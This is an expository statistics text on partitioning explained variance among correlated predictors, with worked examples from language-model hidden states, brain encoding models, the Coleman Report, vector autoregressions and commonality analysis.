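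The penalty on word coefficients can change how much variance words seem to explain. In *Improving predictive models using non-spherical Gaussian priors*, Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories from one indicator per word. The model predicted new data poorly when every word had the same penalty, and far better when the penalty encouraged similar coefficients for words with similar meanings. A low held-out R² for word identity may therefore reflect the penalty more than the hidden state.

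Using the same penalty for every source can also change how much variance is attributed to each one. Suppose that the target has a variance of 1, and that word and position truly explain 0.20 and 0.10 of it. There are 10,000 tokens, and all columns are standardised and uncorrelated. The best penalty for a source is roughly the unexplained variance divided by the average squared coefficient. This is 0.7 / (0.20 / 3,000), or about 10,000, for 3,000 word columns, and 0.7 / (0.10 / 5), or about 35, for five position columns.

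If the common penalty in the joint regression is 10,000, it halves the position coefficients, so position's contribution falls from 0.10 to 0.10 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.075. But in its own regression, position has a small penalty and still explains 0.10. The missing 0.025 then appears in the subset table as variance shared by word and position, although they are uncorrelated.

Without standardisation, using the same penalty for every column can have the opposite effect. A word that occurs ten times in 10,000 tokens has an indicator column with a sum of squares of about 10. A penalty of 100 multiplies its coefficient by 0.09 and that of a standardised position column by 0.99. If word and position are correlated, the regression then attributes to position some of the variance that rare words explain.

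Banded ridge regression gives each source its own penalty. Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant (2019) named the method in *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors*. It needs no special software because, as *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) explains, dividing each source's columns by the square root of its penalty and then running ordinary ridge with a penalty of 1 gives identical predictions. In the example, position would get a penalty near 35 and recover its 0.10.

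Banded ridge can effectively drop a source by giving it a very large penalty. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, simulated sources that duplicated one another's information. Ordinary ridge divided the shared variance equally between them, while banded ridge selected the better source and ignored the other. If the two were identical, the result depended on details such as the starting point of the search. This selection greatly affects shares computed from the coefficients of a single joint model, but it affects the subset table much less, because the joint R² is nearly the same whichever of the two sources the regression uses.

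### When an added source lowers R²

Adding a source can lower held-out R², although it cannot lower R² on the training data. The regression has to estimate more coefficients, and the errors in those estimates may lower held-out R² by more than the source's information raises it.

Feghhi and colleagues found such a case when they fitted all seven subsets of three sources to the brain scans: the position of a sentence in its passage, its length, and the hidden states of an untrained GPT-2 XL. Position and length together had the highest R² in both experiments, and adding the network's hidden states lowered it.

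Negative increments affect every later calculation. Suppose word alone has a held-out R² of 0.30, topic alone 0.05, and both together 0.28. Topic's unique variance is then −0.02, and the shared variance is 0.30 + 0.05 − 0.28 = 0.07, which is more than topic explains in total. Averaged over the two orders of entry, word gets 0.265 and topic 0.015, which add up to the joint R² of 0.28. If a researcher changes the −0.02 to zero, topic gets 0.025 and the sum rises to 0.29.

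A consistent correction has to change the R² values in the table. Feghhi and colleagues replace the R² of each subset with the highest R² of any model that uses only sources from that subset. In the example, the joint value becomes 0.30, topic's unique variance becomes 0, and the averaged shares of 0.275 and 0.025 again sum to the joint value. However, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Choosing the best model on validation data and scoring only that model on the test documents would avoid this bias. Banded ridge can similarly drop a useless source, in effect, by giving it a very large penalty. Large negative increments after banded ridge therefore suggest that the search for penalties failed or that the test documents differ from the training documents.

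Small negative values don't need to be corrected if the true increment is close to zero, because an unbiased estimate of zero is negative about half the time. Legendre interprets negative adjusted fractions as zero, which is reasonable for a single result. But setting them to zero before averaging over many layers or coordinates makes the average too high, because only the positive errors remain.

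### Uncertainty in the shares

Documents should also be the unit for measuring uncertainty. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary across new samples by repeatedly drawing from the existing sample with replacement. Drawing individual tokens treats neighbouring tokens as independent, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

If 500 documents have 1,000 tokens each, and the squared prediction errors of two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.05, then the variance of the average error is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, times what it would be for independent tokens. The 500,000 tokens therefore estimate the average error no more precisely than fewer than 10,000 independent tokens would, and a bootstrap that resamples individual tokens gives a confidence interval about seven times too narrow.

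A document bootstrap draws 500 documents with replacement, keeps all the tokens of each, and recalculates the subset table and the shares. Each draw must use the same documents for every subset, because the errors of different subsets tend to rise and fall together and partly cancel in the increments. The quick version keeps the fitted regressions and redraws only the test documents, so it misses the uncertainty in the coefficients. Refitting the regressions for each draw includes that uncertainty, but the researcher has to split the documents into training and test sets before drawing, or copies of one document can end up in both.

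Permutation tests address the narrower question of whether a source predicts anything at all. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a simple version that shuffles the predictions many times and records the R² each time. The real R² should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. To test unique variance, Legendre recommends shuffling the residuals of a regression that already includes the other sources. No such test exists for shared variance, which is calculated only by subtraction.

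For text, shuffling single tokens has the same flaw as the token bootstrap. Exchanging topic labels between whole documents avoids it. Exchanging positions doesn't work, because every document has the same sequence of positions, so an exchange between documents of equal length changes nothing. Shifting the position features within each document by a random number of tokens, wrapping the end around to the start, would break the link and mostly preserve the similarity between neighbours. With hundreds of documents, even tiny shares will pass such a test, so the size of a share and its interval are usually more informative.

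There is also a formula for confidence intervals on Shapley shares, which average a source's increments over all orders of entry. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) derive it in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* by propagating the known sampling errors of correlations to each R² and then to the shares. In data on 1,203 house sales near the centre of Melbourne, distance to the centre had a share of 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.23.

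Fryer and colleagues tested the intervals in simulations with three predictors and up to 2,000 cases. The 95% intervals contained the true share in more than 85% of the samples in every setting with at least ten cases. These intervals performed better than bootstrap intervals in samples of up to about 50, but not always in larger ones. In some simulations where all variables were uncorrelated, and the true shares were therefore zero, the bootstrap intervals never contained zero. This is presumably because shares based on training-data R² can't be negative and are almost always slightly positive. Held-out shares can be positive or negative, so they don't have this problem.

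The formula assumes that cases are independent and that the joint distribution is elliptical, like the normal distribution, or belongs to a somewhat wider family. Tokens are not independent, and the distribution of 0/1 word indicators is far from elliptical. Fryer and colleagues also treat each source as a single column. The document bootstrap is therefore safer for hidden states.

### Measurement error in a source

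Measuring a source badly biases the estimates, even with more text or a better penalty. The current word and its position are known exactly, but topic labels usually come from a classifier that makes mistakes. Some of the variance due to topic is then attributed to any correlated source that is measured more accurately.

Suppose a topic score correlates 0.6 with the target and 0.5 with word frequency, and that frequency predicts the target only through its correlation with topic. Frequency then correlates 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with the target. Now suppose we can only measure the topic score with reliability 0.5, so half of the measured score's variance is random error. The measured score's correlations with the target and with frequency are then √0.5 times those of the true score.

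| | Topic measured exactly | Topic with reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R², topic alone | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| R², frequency alone | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| R², both | 0.36 | 0.206 |
| Unique variance of topic | 0.27 | 0.116 |
| Unique variance of frequency | 0 | 0.026 |

Frequency now has a unique variance of 0.026, although it would add nothing if the true topic were included. Averaged over both orders, its share of the joint R² rises from 12.5% to 28%. Held-out scoring and a document bootstrap would not remove the unique variance, because frequency does improve predictions when the topic score is this noisy. But this improvement does not show that the hidden state depends on frequency apart from topic.

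Larger samples make this mistake more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied claims that one psychological measure helps predict an outcome even after controlling for another. They found that tests of such claims can have false positive rates close to 100% when samples are large and the measures are moderately reliable. Research on hidden states often meets both conditions because it uses millions of tokens and imperfect labels.

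Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which represent the true score and the measurement error separately. These models need information about reliability, which a researcher could get by having two annotators or two independent classifiers label the same documents. A simpler check is to recalculate the table for several plausible reliabilities. If a unique share disappears when we assume topic's reliability is 0.8, it is only weak evidence of a unique contribution.

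### The number of regressions

Fitting every subset of k sources takes 2^k regressions, and cross-validation multiplies that number. With ten sources, five folds and 20 candidate penalties, the non-empty subsets take 102,300 fits, not counting any splits within the training folds. Giving each source its own penalty adds many more. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* tries 18 values for each of two sources, or 324 pairs, and the same grid for four sources would have 104,976 combinations. Dupré la Tour and colleagues consider grid search impractical beyond three or four sources and use random search or gradient descent instead.

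Much of the remaining work is repetitive. Fitting a linear regression requires only the sums of squares and products of its columns and the target. A researcher can calculate these once for all the sources, then use the relevant block for each subset. The same kind of sums from the test documents give the held-out error. Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted and scored their regressions this way. If all the coordinates of a hidden state use the same set of penalties, they can also share the matrix inversion, which takes the most computation.

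Sampling saves more computation when the aim is an average over orders of entry. Twenty sources have 1,048,576 subsets, but one order of entry passes through only 20 non-empty ones. A hundred random orders need at most 1,901 regressions, since they all end with the full set. The sampling error in the resulting shares falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders, but explained variance is never estimated for most subsets.

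Merging 12 sources into four groups reduces the number of subsets from 4,096 to 16. The table still covers every subset of the groups, but it gives only one share for each group. The most natural groups are sources that overlap heavily, such as several measures of word frequency, because the division among them would be the least stable part of the result. If only one order of adding the sources makes sense for the question, 12 sources need only 12 regressions.

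## Entering sources one after another

A sequential decomposition adds sources to the regression in a chosen order. The researcher fits the first source alone and records its R², adds the next source and records the increase, and continues until every source is in. Each source's share is the increase at the step where it entered. The two-source example has two possible orders:

| Order of entry | Share of source 1 | Share of source 2 | Sum |
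|---|---|---|---|
| source 1, then source 2 | 0.360 | 0.053 | 0.413 |
| source 2, then source 1 | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.413 |

Source 1 gets 87% of the explained variance if it enters first and 40% if it enters second. The difference follows from Grömping's formula, in which the second source to enter gets only its own piece of the variance multiplied by one minus the squared correlation between the sources. For source 2, this is 0.071 × 0.75 = 0.053. The first source to enter gets the rest of the explained variance.

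The shares add up exactly in both orders because the intermediate R² values cancel. With three sources A, B and C,

R²(A) + [R²(A, B) − R²(A)] + [R²(A, B, C) − R²(A, B)] = R²(A, B, C).

The increases in R² add up to the total for any order of entry, even one that makes no sense. This also holds for held-out R², even if some of the increases are negative. A correct sum therefore confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that the order is sensible.

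A source sometimes gets a larger share of the explained variance by entering second. If the two sources correlated at −0.2, as in the earlier case of suppression, source 1 would get 0.360 by entering first and 0.510 by entering second.

Some researchers set the order by stepwise selection, which at each step adds whichever source raises R² most. Grömping warns that the resulting shares can be quite arbitrary. Suppose two sources correlate 0.8 with each other, and 0.60 and 0.59 with the target. Stepwise selection enters the source with the 0.60 correlation first and assigns it 0.360 out of a joint R² of 0.394. If a new sample swaps the two correlations with the target, the same source enters second and its share falls to 0.034.

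### The dispute over the Coleman Report

Choosing the order in advance avoids this instability, but researchers must then justify their choice. The best-known dispute about such a choice concerns the Coleman Report, a 1966 US government study led by the sociologist James Coleman. Coleman's team entered family background before school characteristics and concluded that schools have little influence on achievement that is independent of a child's background and social context.

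Education Next's *What Matters for Student Achievement* (2016) uses parents' education and teachers' experience to illustrate the problem. Suppose both are strongly related to achievement, and children of better-educated parents tend to have more experienced teachers. If parents' education enters first, it gets credit for all the variance the two share. Teachers' experience gets credit only for the part of its variation unrelated to family background, so it seems to matter little.

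In *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, a retrospective on the report, Gamoran and Long (2006) give its figures for ninth graders. Five sets of school characteristics accounted for 8% of the variance in verbal test scores. Among these sets, student body characteristics accounted for 5% of the variance and teacher qualities for 1%. A model that also included two family background factors and one measure of pupils' attitudes explained 38%. The share assigned to school characteristics could differ if the sources were entered in another order.

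In *The Determinants of Scholastic Achievement*, Bowles and Levin (1968) objected that the Coleman report's statistical techniques were inappropriate for sources that depend on each other. They also criticised the report for measuring school resources poorly and controlling inadequately for social background. These two flaws probably have opposite effects, since poor measurement tends to lower the share of variance credited to school resources, while inadequate control credits some of the effect of background to schools or classmates.

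How much the order can matter is clear from a hypothetical case in Cain and Watts (1968), in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*. They suppose that

outcome = 1 + school quality + 2 × background + noise,

where quality, background and noise each have a variance of 1. They then imagine that all schools have wheels, so that a government can move good schools to advantaged or disadvantaged communities. Moving them changes only the correlation between quality and background.

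| Correlation of quality and background | Share of quality, entering first | Share of quality, entering second | Joint R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.750 |
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.094 | 0.875 |

One more unit of school quality raises the outcome by one point in every row. If good schools are in advantaged communities, as in the last row, quality accounts for more than half of the explained variance when it enters first and about a tenth when it enters second. If good schools are in disadvantaged communities, quality accounts for none of it when it enters first, because the benefit of good schools and the disadvantage of their pupils cancel out.

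Cain and Watts thought that neither critics nor defenders had a theory of achievement that would make the order worth arguing about. They recommended regression coefficients instead, rescaled so that policymakers could compare the effects of spending the same amount on different improvements. They answered the objection that publishing the report's coefficients would encourage reckless interpretations by arguing that reporting shares of variance is no more responsible just because the shares always lie between 0 and 1.

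The rationale for Coleman's order is that children have a family before they have a school. But families also influence which school a child attends, so entering family first credits family with any benefit that advantaged children get from better schools. This is reasonable when asking how much of the difference in achievement stems from the family, but not when asking whether better schools would help.

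The stronger defence is empirical. As Gamoran and Long recount, Hanushek and Kain tried other orders of entry in 1972 and still found that school resources had a limited effect. Smith's reanalysis the same year used regression coefficients instead of explained variance and reached a similar conclusion. The critics were right about the method, but the order of entry was probably not the main reason measured resources explained so little.

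Another likely reason is that resources varied little between schools. A source that hardly varies can't explain much variance no matter when it is entered, even if changing it would have a large effect. Education Next's example is the length of the school year, which was similar almost everywhere.

The result also depends on what counts as a school factor. According to Education Week (2006), Borman and Dowling reanalyzed data on 56,000 of the original ninth graders and attributed up to 40% of the variation in achievement to school factors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier reanalyses. Gamoran and Long note that there are systematic differences in achievement between schools in models with a separate term for each school, which captures all of its stable characteristics. Researchers have had much less success tracing those differences to characteristics they can measure.

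### The order of economic shocks

Economists face the same choice when they study how interest rates, output and prices move together. A vector autoregression predicts each of these series from the past values of all of them. Its prediction errors for the same quarter are usually correlated. For example, interest rates may tend to be unexpectedly high when output is. To divide a forecast's uncertainty among the series, economists first need to turn these correlated errors into uncorrelated shocks.

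The Cholesky decomposition separates correlated errors into uncorrelated shocks, taking the series in a chosen order. The first series' shock is its whole error. Each later series' shock is the part of its error that the earlier shocks don't predict.

Suppose two errors, u₁ and u₂, each have a variance of 1 and correlate 0.5. With series 1 first,

u₁ = e₁

u₂ = 0.5 e₁ + 0.866 e₂,

where the shocks e₁ and e₂ are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Series 1 then accounts for 0.5², or 25%, of the variance of u₂. With series 2 first, it accounts for none of it, and series 2 accounts for 25% of the variance of u₁. Both versions reproduce the variances and the correlation exactly, so the fit can't show which order is right.

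The same algebra gives the sequential shares of R². In the two-source example, the joint prediction was 0.467 times source 1 plus 0.267 times source 2. Writing source 1 as e₁ and source 2 as 0.5 e₁ + 0.866 e₂ turns the prediction into 0.6 e₁ + 0.231 e₂. The squared coefficients, 0.360 and 0.053, are the shares of sources 1 and 2 when source 1 is entered first.

In a vector autoregression, ordering the series assumes that no series responds within the same period to shocks to series later in the order. An economist might put output before interest rates because firms take months to react to a change in rates. Another might put interest rates first because the central bank receives output figures late. These assumptions are easier to believe for monthly data than for yearly data, because a year leaves time for both reactions.

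### Gelbach's alternative for coefficients

Economists also add variables in sequence to explain a difference between groups. For example, they start with the raw wage gap between two groups of workers, add schooling to the regression, then add test scores, and credit each variable with the amount by which the gap shrinks. In *When Do Covariates Matter?*, Gelbach (2016) showed that each variable's credit depends on the order in which the variables are added when they are correlated, and proposed an alternative that doesn't depend on the order.

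The alternative uses the standard formula for omitted-variable bias. Let b(base) be the wage gap with no added variables and b(full) the gap that remains with all of them in the regression. For schooling and test scores,

b(base) − b(full) = γ₁δ₁ + γ₂δ₂.

γ₁ is the coefficient of schooling in the full regression, and δ₁ is the difference in average schooling between the groups. γ₂ and δ₂ are the same quantities for test scores. Schooling accounts for γ₁δ₁ of the gap and test scores for γ₂δ₂. Both coefficients come from the full regression, so the analyst doesn't have to choose an order for entering the two sources.

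Suppose two groups' average log wages differ by 0.24. The groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations in schooling and 1 in test scores, and the two variables correlate 0.5 within each group. In the full regression, one standard deviation of either variable adds 0.10 to log wages, leaving 0.10 of the gap unexplained.

| Method | Schooling | Test scores | Total explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling first | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
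| Test scores first | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Gelbach's decomposition | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Schooling seems to explain a quarter of the raw gap if it enters the regression first, but seems to widen the gap slightly if it enters after test scores. This is because test scores, when alone in the regression, also pick up the effect of schooling and overcorrect for it.

Gelbach's method would also work for hidden states. For each coordinate, a researcher could estimate how much of the average difference between noun and verb states comes from position and how much from the preceding word. This would divide a difference between averages, which is a sum of one term per source. Explained variance squares that kind of sum, which brings back the cross terms between correlated sources, so the method can't divide R² in the same way. The method also depends on the full regression being correctly specified,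 and strongly correlated sources make that regression's coefficients imprecise.

### Residualisation

Residualisation seems to avoid the choice of order by removing the correlation before the main regression. The researcher predicts one source from the other and keeps only the residual, the part the prediction misses. In the two-source example, the residual of source 2 is source 2 minus 0.5 times source 1. It has a variance of 0.75 and a covariance of 0.2 with the target, so its R² is 0.2² / 0.75 = 0.053.

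This is the value source 2 gets when it enters second, so residualising source 2 is equivalent to entering source 1 first. Residualising source 1 instead would give source 1 a value of 0.163. When a paper describes one source as "controlled for" another on the basis of this method, its result depends on an order of entry, even if the paper never states one.

A common shortcut is to remove source 1 from the hidden state and then use the original source 2 to predict what is left. This gives 0.040 instead of 0.053, because source 2 still contains variation it shares with source 1, and that variation no longer helps predict the rest of the hidden state. The shortfall would be larger if the sources were more strongly correlated.

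Ridge regression causes a different error. Its penalty shrinks the coefficients, so it removes too little of source 1 from source 2. If ridge halves the coefficient of 0.5 in the example, the residual becomes source 2 minus 0.25 times source 1, and its R² rises to 0.151, nearly three times source 2's actual unique variance.

Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*, compared residualisation with variance partitioning, which fits the sources separately and together and obtains a source's unique variance by subtraction. They tested residualisation with both ridge and ordinary least squares. On simulated data where the true unique variance was known, variance partitioning slightly overestimated it, while both kinds of residualisation tended to underestimate it. Least squares came closer to the true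 value than ridge.

They then used brain scans of people reading stories. In these scans, 985 features of word meaning predicted activity in the visual cortex, where one would expect the text's appearance to matter rather than its meaning. They tested whether visual features would account for this prediction. When the visual features were counts of the 26 letters, all three methods left little unique variance to meaning. With 4,028 measures of visual motion instead, variance partitioning left the least to meaning and residualisation with ridge left the most.

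Incomplete removal of shared information would explain the difference between letters and motion, because ridge regression can estimate the 26 letter columns with little shrinkage but usually needs a much stronger penalty for the 4,028 motion columns. Incomplete removal would not explain the underestimates in the simulations, because leaving shared information in a source tends to raise its apparent unique variance. The true unique variance in the brain data is also unknown, so variance partitioning did better there only if word meaning has no effect of its own in the visual cortex, which is plausible but not certain.

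With ordinary least squares at every step, residualisation and variance partitioning give identical results on the training data, whatever the relation between the sources. Schultheiß and colleagues conclude that residualisation, unlike variance partitioning, requires a check that the sources are linearly related, but this contrast seems overstated. The differences they found between the methods probably come from penalties and scoring on held-out data. Both methods miss curved relations, such as the one between position and word frequency, unless the regression includes curved terms.

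For hidden states, taking the difference between two R² values from the subset table seems simplest. This gives the same quantity as residualisation, and banded ridge can set a suitable penalty for each source.

### Ranking the features of a sparse autoencoder

Sequential shares also appear when researchers rank the parts of a hidden state and measure how much the top few explain. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of learned directions called features. Only some features are active for any one input. Munigety trained one with 1,024 features on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 2,000 prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is the name that occurs only once, here "Mary".

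About 87 features were active per prompt, and the full set reconstructed 99.7% of the variance in 500 new prompts. Munigety then ranked the features by the size of their activation and, separately, by their selectivity for names, meaning how much more active a feature is when its name is the right answer than when the same name is the wrong one. The top ten features by activation size explained 84% of the variance, while the top ten by selectivity explained 21% and the top fifteen explained 31%.

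Munigety takes this to mean that the features associated with names account for less than a third of what the hidden state encodes. But ranking by activation gave a new top ten for each prompt, so the whole test could include many more than ten features, whereas ranking by selectivity gave the same features throughout.

Most of those fixed features are also inactive on any given prompt. The ten most selective belong to ten different names, and each is strongly active mainly when its name is the answer. Keeping all fifteen therefore probably keeps one or two strongly active features per prompt. The single most active feature on each prompt explained 25%, which may be a fairer comparison for the 31% than the 84% is.

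The 31% also depends on the scoring method. Munigety set all the other features to zero and passed the chosen fifteen through the autoencoder's trained decoder, without fitting a new regression. The decoder's weights were trained for use with all the features together. A regression on the same fifteen activations could adjust the weights to make up for missing features that are correlated with the chosen ones. It would explain at least as much as the decoder on the data used to fit it, so 31% probably understates what these features can predict.

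A small example separates this effect from that of order. Suppose a coordinate is the sum of two features' contributions, which each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. The total variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. If only one feature is kept, the error is the other's contribution, which has a variance of 1, so the first feature explains 67% of the variance and the second adds 33%. Reversing the order swaps the two features' shares. If the coordinate were instead regressed on one feature alone, that feature would explain 75%.

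Correlation thus affects how credit is divided within a set of features, but not the total for the full set. The 84% and 21% come from different sets, so reordering either set would not reduce the gap. To measure the effect of correlation, a researcher could enter the same fifteen features in many random orders and see how much each one's share changes. To measure the effect of choosing new features for each prompt, the researcher could compare the 84% with the score of a fixed top ten, ranked by average activation.

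### When an order is justified

Nested sources have a natural order, with the coarser one first, because it would add nothing after the finer one.

Time can also justify an order, since later words can't affect the state for an earlier word and later layers can't affect earlier layers. But it doesn't justify entering one attention head before another in the same layer.

Time order rules out an effect of the later source on the earlier one, but it does not show that the earlier source produced the variance they share. Two neighbouring words may both reflect the topic of the passage, for example, and entering the earlier word first would attribute the topic's effect on both words to the earlier one. Ordering by time is safer if such common causes are entered before either source.

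A causal order needs assumptions that the regression can't test. Grömping describes two causal diagrams with three sources and one target. Source 1 influences the other sources and the target in one diagram, and source 2 does so in the other. Both diagrams lead to the same regression equation.

Suppose source 1 has no direct effect on the target, so that its coefficient is zero. In the diagram where it influences the other two sources, it still affects the target through them, so it deserves some credit and should enter first. In the other diagram, a share of zero seems far more reasonable, so it should enter last. The data fit both diagrams equally well.

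Even when researchers agree on a causal diagram, the order can depend on the question. Writers usually have a topic before they choose their words, so topic should enter first if the question is how much of the hidden state's variation traces back to what a text is about. The current word should enter first if the question is whether the state reflects the topic beyond what can be inferred from that word. If topic is source 1 and the current word is source 2 in the two-source example, topic would get 0.360 when it enters first and 0.163 when it enters second.

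## Separating unique from shared variance

Sequential regression assigns the variance that two sources both predict to whichever source enters first. A researcher can avoid this choice by reporting that variance separately. In the two-source example, source 1 adds 0.163 when it enters last and source 2 adds 0.053. These increases are their unique variances, and the rest of the joint R² is shared:

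| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to source 1 | 0.413 − 0.25 | 0.163 |
| Unique to source 2 | 0.413 − 0.36 | 0.053 |
| Shared | 0.36 + 0.25 − 0.413 | 0.197 |
| Unexplained | 1 − 0.413 | 0.587 |

The order of entry only determines which source the shared variance of 0.197 is assigned to. Reporting the shared variance separately removes the need to justify an order, but it leaves nearly half of the explained variance unassigned.

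### One calculation with two names

Ecologists call this calculation variation partitioning. In *Partialling out the Spatial Component of Ecological Variation*, Borcard, Legendre and Drapeau (1992) wanted to know whether the environment still explains which species live where after spatial patterns are removed. They divided the variation in species abundance into a purely environmental part, a purely spatial part, an environmental part that is spatially structured, and an unexplained remainder. One of their examples was a community of mites in a peat bog. According to Legendre, the data covered 35 species in 70 soil cores.

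The purely spatial part is the hardest to interpret. According to Legendre, it may reflect an unmeasured environmental variable, a nonlinear effect of a measured one, or a process such as competition or dispersal. Its size also depends on how the researcher describes space. The first analyses of the mite data used a cubic polynomial of the coordinates, which captures only broad patterns. A later set of finer spatial functions explained much more of the variation in the mite data. Position in a text raises a similar problem, because its unique variance includes the effect of any unmeasured source that changes with position.

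In other fields, the calculation is called commonality analysis. Newton and Spurrell (1967), in *A Development of Multiple Regression for the Analysis of Routine Data*, derived quantities they called "elements" from a limited number of regressions and used them on industrial data. Alexander Mood, who co-wrote the Coleman Report, soon brought the same idea to research on schools. Researchers there could avoid the dispute about order by reporting the variance that family and school share without crediting it to either.

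Course notes from the University of Alberta treat the two names as interchangeable, but some people use "variance partitioning" only for targets with many columns. The two traditions developed separately enough that Ray‐Mukherjee, Nimon and colleagues (2014), in *Using commonality analysis in multiple regressions*, were still recommending commonality analysis to ecologists 22 years after Borcard and colleagues' paper.

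Legendre warns that the overlap is an intersection and not an interaction. The earlier example with "walk" and "run", in which the two samples differ only in their frequencies, shows the difference:

| Share of the variance of the averages | Balanced sample | Unbalanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to word | 64% | 28% |
| Unique to class | 29% | 12% |
| Shared by word and class | 0% | 57% |
| Interaction | 7% | 3% |

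The interaction is present in both samples, but shared variance appears only in the unbalanced one, where word and class are correlated. That correlation comes from the text, so the shared variance would appear even if the network had no interaction.

### Three or more sources

Three sources A, B and C have seven components: three unique, three shared by a pair, and one shared by all three. The formulas add and subtract R² values from the subset table:

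unique to A = R²(A, B, C) − R²(B, C)

shared by A and B only = R²(A, C) + R²(B, C) − R²(C) − R²(A, B, C)

shared by all three = R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(C) − R²(A, B) − R²(A, C) − R²(B, C) + R²(A, B, C)

The other components follow by exchanging letters. Ladislas Nalborczyk, in *Making sense of commonality analysis*, works through an example with simulated data in which the three sources explain 0.360, 0.160 and 0.250 on their own and 0.524 together:

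| Component | Value | Share of joint R² |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to source 1 | 0.216 | 41% |
| Unique to source 2 | 0.014 | 3% |
| Unique to source 3 | 0.111 | 21% |
| Shared by 1 and 2 only | 0.044 | 8% |
| Shared by 1 and 3 only | 0.037 | 7% |
| Shared by 2 and 3 only | 0.040 | 8% |
| Shared by all three | 0.063 | 12% |

Source 2 explains 0.160 of the variance on its own, but only 0.014 is unique to it. The table shows that it shares 0.044 with source 1 only, 0.040 with source 3 only, and 0.063 with both. Sequential regression would not show this breakdown, because it gives each source a single number.

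To get the formula for any component, we multiply one factor per source and put a minus sign in front. The factor is one minus the source's letter, such as (1 − A), if the source shares the component, and the letter alone if it does not. For the variance shared by A and B only, this gives −(1 − A)(1 − B)C = −C + AC + BC − ABC. Replacing each product with the R² of a regression on the sources in it gives the formula above. Any constant left over drops out because a regression without sources explains nothing.

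With four sources, the formulas are already long enough to cause mistakes. Nimon, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Erratum*, corrected a table of these formulas they had published two years earlier, because the last term of the last formula had the wrong sign. All the components must add up to the joint R², so summing them is a useful check. A sign error of that kind would raise the sum by twice the joint R².

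Dividing the variance explained by k sources gives 2^k − 1 components, one for every non-empty subset of the sources. Four sources give 15 components and ten give 1,023, which is too many to interpret even if each one is estimated perfectly.

### Grouping the sources

Grouping related sources reduces the number of regressions and keeps the list of components readable, because the number of components rises from three with two groups to 15 with four. Ecologists group variables this way when they compare a table of soil measurements with a table of spatial variables. For a hidden state, the groups might be lexical sources (the current word, its frequency and its length), structural sources (position and grammatical class) and topic.

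Grouping only adds up components that the full analysis would list separately. If sources 1 and 2 in Nalborczyk's example form a group, the group's unique variance is 0.216 + 0.014 + 0.044 = 0.274, which includes the variance they share only with each other. Source 3's unique variance is still 0.111, and the remaining three components add up to a shared variance of 0.139.

The way sources are grouped affects how much variance looks unique to each. Suppose a researcher includes two nearly identical measures of word frequency. As separate sources, both will usually have a unique variance close to zero, because removing one leaves the other in the regression. As a group, their unique variance includes everything that only word frequency explains. Sources in a long, fine-grained list tend to have small unique variances for this reason alone. It seems safest to choose the groups based on the research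 question before looking at the results.

### Negative shared variance

Shared variance can be negative. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, source 1 explains half of the target's variance, source 2 explains none of it, and together they explain all of it. The components are then

unique to source 1 = 1 − 0 = 1

unique to source 2 = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

shared = 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

This happens when source 2 can be used to remove irrelevant variation from source 1. Suppose a coordinate of the hidden state depends only on topic, but the only available topic score is the true topic plus the length of the text. True topic and length are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The score predicts half of the coordinate's variance. Length predicts none of it by itself, but subtracting length from the score leaves the true topic, which predicts the coordinate perfectly. With all variables rescaled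 to a variance of 1, the formulas in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* give coefficients of 1.41 for the score and −1 for length.

Length has a unique variance of 0.5 here, although the coordinate has nothing to do with length. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations aligned with human visual cortex* (2025) compares neural networks as predictors of brain activity and warns that this effect, suppression, could inflate its estimates of how much other networks explain beyond its own network. Those estimates were very small anyway. The risk was probably also lower than the paper implies, because its regressions did not allow negative coefficients and so could not subtract one network's contribution from another's.

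Shared variance does not measure how strongly two sources are correlated. If the sources in the two-source example keep their correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the target while the correlation between them changes, the components change as follows:

| Correlation between the sources | Joint R² | Unique to source 1 | Unique to source 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.760 | 0.510 | 0.400 | −0.150 |
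| 0 | 0.610 | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.163 | 0.053 | 0.197 |
| 0.8 | 0.361 | 0.111 | 0.001 | 0.249 |
| 0.99 | 0.804 | 0.554 | 0.444 | −0.194 |

The shared variance rises, then falls, and becomes negative again when the correlation between the sources exceeds 0.984. At 0.99 the two sources are almost identical, but the small difference between them predicts the target well. Even a little measurement error in the sources would usually eliminate this effect.

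Xiang and colleagues calculate that shared variance is negative for half of all possible combinations of the three correlations. Their calculation treats every combination as equally likely, which is not true of real data. In the example, the correlation between the sources can range from −0.39 to 0.99, and shared variance is positive over most of that range. Sources that measure similar things and predict the target in the same direction will usually have positive shared variance.

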